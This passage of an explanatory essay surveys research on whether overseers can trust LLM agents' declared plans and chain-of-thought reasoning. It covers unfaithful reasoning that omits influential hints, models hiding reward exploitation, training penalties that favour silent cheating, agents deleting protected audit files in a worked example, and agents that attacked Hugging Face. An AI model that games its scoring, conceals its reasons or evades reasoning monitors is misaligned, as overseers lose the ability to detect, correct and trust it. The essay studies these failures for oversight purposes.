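People wrote those plans, but *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents carry out plans they have written themselves. Three models each wrote a plan and then worked one step at a time with the plan in their context. A run counted as keeping to its plan only if every step that could be checked happened in the declared order, though extra actions were allowed in between. The share of runs that passed ranged from 12% for Gemma-4-26B on software repairs to 68% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on one set of web tasks. The models kept to long plans much less often. On simulated household tasks, Gemma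 kept to about 92% of its shortest plans and to none with eight or more steps.

This is a strict test. If an agent has an 85% chance of carrying out each step as declared, independently of the others, it will complete a five-step plan in order 44% of the time and a ten-step plan 20% of the time. An agent can therefore fail it often and still do most of what it planned. But the step it skips may be an important one, such as asking the administrator before deleting anything.

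Oota and colleagues also built programs that run the plan's steps, which keeps the agent to the plan's structure, although some of the programs let the model revise later steps. Success on the household tasks rose from 48% to 92%, and on software repairs from 36% to 44%. Reading a plan is much more informative in a scaffold like this, or in CaMeL, where the plan is a program that ordinary software executes. But the model may still have choices within a step. For example, the step "Delete the expired backups" doesn't show whether the agent will treat a backup named "audit-2021-keep" as expired.

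### Measuring faithfulness

An overseer would want to read the chain of thought to predict choices like that one. Whether this works depends on the chain of thought's faithfulness, which *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) defines as whether a model accurately states the factors that influence its output.

Nobody has a complete list of those factors, so researchers plant one. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and they check whether its reasoning acknowledges this:

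faithfulness rate = switches where the reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

Suppose the administrator adds, "I think the marketing folder is all junk." In 100 test accounts, this remark leads the agent to delete 40 marketing folders that it would otherwise have kept. The agent mentions her remark in 10 of those cases and gives only other reasons, such as the age of the files, in the remaining 30. Its faithfulness rate is 10/40, or 25%, because the rate excludes the 60 accounts where the remark changed nothing.

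In 2023, Turpin and colleagues biased the prompts they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, for instance by including a user's guess at the answer. They found that the models sometimes argued for the suggested answer without mentioning the bias. A language agent's plan might likewise serve something other than the agent's stated goal, with no sign of this in its reasoning.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that nobody would give biased prompts to the model in a language agent. They also tried similar prompts on GPT-4 and found that it didn't produce incorrect answers or reasoning.

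The first reply doesn't apply to an agent that reads files, emails and messages from other agents, since these are full of other people's opinions. The second shows that GPT-4 resisted the bias, but not that it would have reported a bias that did affect it. If the hint never changes the answer, there are no cases in which to measure faithfulness.

Later models did provide such cases. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Outcome-based reinforcement learning raised these rates only modestly before they levelled off. When this training taught a model to exploit flaws in its scoring, the model mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. That result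 matters most for agents, because people most need to read a model's reasoning when it has learned to cheat.

Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with published weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and the same six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. But the rates also depend on the scoring method. Young notes that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

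Which text people read also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares models' reasoning with the answers they gave the user in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning referred to the hint but the answer didn't. The reverse happened in 0.5%. The count relies on keywords, so it includes reasoning that mentions a hint without admitting its influence. Still, an administrator who reads only the agent's closing report will probably miss a lot that is in its reasoning.

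### What an unmentioned hint means

Researchers disagree about how much these rates prove. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) objects to treating a chain of thought as an account of how a model reached its answer. It estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought treat them this way. The share was higher among papers on autonomous systems, at 17 of 27.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that a network does many things in parallel, so any explanation in words has to leave something out. An unmentioned hint may mean the explanation is incomplete rather than false. The paper also warns that developers might train models to mention hints instead of reporting what determined the answer.

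That is a fair criticism of the measure, but it doesn't help the storage company much. If the agent deleted the marketing folder because of a casual remark but wrote only about file dates in its reasoning, the administrator will draw the wrong conclusion, even though everything the agent wrote about the dates may be true. She might correct the dates and expect the agent to keep the folder next time.

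Tests with planted hints also examine only one factor that the researchers chose in advance. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes experiments that test whether changing parts of ordinary prompts changes the model's behaviour. In some cases, the model's reasoning gave no false cause but left out so much that nobody could have predicted its action from it.

An agent's good track record doesn't show that its stated reasoning is faithful, either. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measures faithfulness differently, by which reasoning steps an answer depends on. The model tended to be less certain about its less faithful answers, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80, but there was no consistent link between faithfulness and correctness. If agents behave the same way, the storage agent's explanations may be least reliable for the files it is least sure about, which are the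 ones the administrator most wants explained.

### When the model needs to write

A model can easily use a hint in a multiple-choice question without mentioning it, since it only has to pick the suggested letter. But a plan to bypass a folder's protection may take many steps, and there is a good argument that models have to write down much of their multi-step reasoning.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass information through a fixed number of layers for each piece of text they produce. This limits how many calculation steps a model can do in sequence without writing. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can read it back and continue from there. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) argues that transformers therefore have to put their reasoning into text on difficult tasks. It adds that models struggle to keep information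 out of that text even when instructed to.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad rather than as the model's account of itself. A person's rough working on a long sum usually shows how she is getting the answer, though it doesn't explain why she wants it.

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) tested this on a task much like the storage agent's. Their agent had to archive log files without touching any locked ones. It received a background message when a file's lock changed, but the message didn't include whether the file was now locked, so the agent had to work this out from the history. One small model, Qwen3-8B, broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file when it acted without reasoning, and in about 2% when it reasoned before each action. Replacing the reasoning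 with a row of dots didn't give the same benefit, so the content of the text mattered.

The researchers then replaced the agent's reasoning with reasoning written for a history in which one lock was different. The agent acted on the new reasoning, even though its actual history contradicted that reasoning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar result in grid worlds, where agents followed reasoning transplanted from other decisions. These results are better evidence than hint tests provide that the text helps produce the action, at least in small models on tasks that require keeping track of changes.

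Old reasoning was a much worse guide. In 75 cases, Qwen3-8B's notes correctly described a file as unlocked, and then a message announced a change that locked it. When the agent acted without new reasoning, it moved the locked file in 31 cases with its notes and in 10 without them. An administrator who reads last week's notes may learn what the agent concluded then, but not whether it has taken account of anything since.

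An agent's stated reasoning may not support its action, even when the text helps to produce that action. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had models play poker and state their reasoning and decision before each move. The move contradicted the stated decision in only 0.7% to 1.8% of cases, depending on the model, but the decision often didn't follow from the reasoning. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated that it had a 42% chance of winning and needed a 16.7% chance to justify staying in. It restated a rule to raise when the gap was that large, then decided only to match the bet because its hand looked weak.

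Of the 218 errors in which Haiku misapplied its own rule, 99.5% were too cautious, so it had a tendency the rule didn't mention. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically reduced such errors from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. The consistent part of the text is less useful to an overseer than it sounds, because the scaffold already receives the action as a tool request. The storage company would learn more from the reasons, but those were less reliable.

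### How training can change the text

In the earlier example, an attempt that spared the audit files scored 0.6, and one that deleted them undetected scored 0.7. Suppose the developers notice the model reasoning about deleting these files and start subtracting 0.3 in training whenever its reasoning discusses this. An attempt that deletes the files and discusses it now scores 0.4, but one that deletes them without discussing it still scores 0.7, so training favours silent deletion. Without the penalty, both score 0.7. The model still learns to cheat, but training doesn't reward it for hiding this, and someone reading the reasoning may notice and fix the scoring.

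The difficulty of the task also matters. If a model that didn't write about the deletion succeeded only half the time, and failure scored nothing, silent deletion would average 0.35 and sparing the files would be the best option. The penalty is most harmful when the model is capable enough to cheat without writing anything down.

Pachocki says that OpenAI has tried not to supervise its models' reasoning for this reason. It hid the chain of thought from users of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, mainly so that it wouldn't later come under pressure to train that text to look acceptable. He describes reading chains of thought as OpenAI's main bet for checking whether alignment training has worked.

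He now reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less, for three reasons. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Finally, better pre-training has made them much smarter even when they write no reasoning.

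Each of these weakens a different part of the case for reading the text. Supervising nearby messages makes it harder to keep training pressure away from the reasoning. A model that can manipulate its reasoning may no longer be bad at keeping information out of it. And a model that can do more without writing needs the scratchpad less. Pachocki gives no measurements, but he is reporting a weakness in his own company's main method, so he has little reason to exaggerate it. He says the method remains critical for studying the Astra class of models, even as OpenAI's ability to rely on it declines.

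*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among others, calls readable reasoning a unique opportunity for safety but accepts that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. It adds that models' writing might drift away from legible English, or that developers might adopt designs that reason in numbers instead of words. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that reading chains of thought was effective for detecting misbehaviour, but warned that this might not last under different training methods or in larger models.

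Pachocki doesn't think the decline is necessarily permanent. He hopes OpenAI can find ways to make reasoning more informative again, and wants to both read it and monitor the network's internal activity directly. That would be a large change from the original idea of reading only the sentences.

### How much of the premise survives

An overseer can learn an agent's instructions from its goal file, which was never possible with the robot arm that flipped the Lego brick, but she can't infer from them that the agent has no other aim. The premise that an agent's goal and plan can be read from its text holds up best for plans that the scaffold enforces, and then only for the steps the scaffold controls. A plan that is only in the context is a forecast of what the agent will do, and the results from Oota and colleagues suggest that it gets much less reliable as the plan gets longer.

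The chain of thought can reveal things that the other two leave out. METR could establish why agents attacked Hugging Face largely because many of them wrote down their motives. But readable reasoning can only serve as a warning if a person or program reads it in time, and OpenAI didn't connect the attack with its agents until a week after it ended.

Finding a forbidden plan in an agent's reasoning is also much stronger evidence than not finding one. Suppose that 5% of storage agents would knowingly delete an audit file, and that the others never write about doing so. On a difficult job, 90% of the agents that would delete a file discuss it first, so an agent whose reasoning doesn't mention deletion has only about a 0.5% chance of deleting one. On an easy job, where only 40% discuss it, the chance is still about 3%. These numbers are invented, but Pachocki's reasons suggest that more jobs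 will become easy in this sense as models improve. Deleting a file is already very easy, so the storage company shouldn't be much reassured by reasoning that doesn't mention the audit archive.
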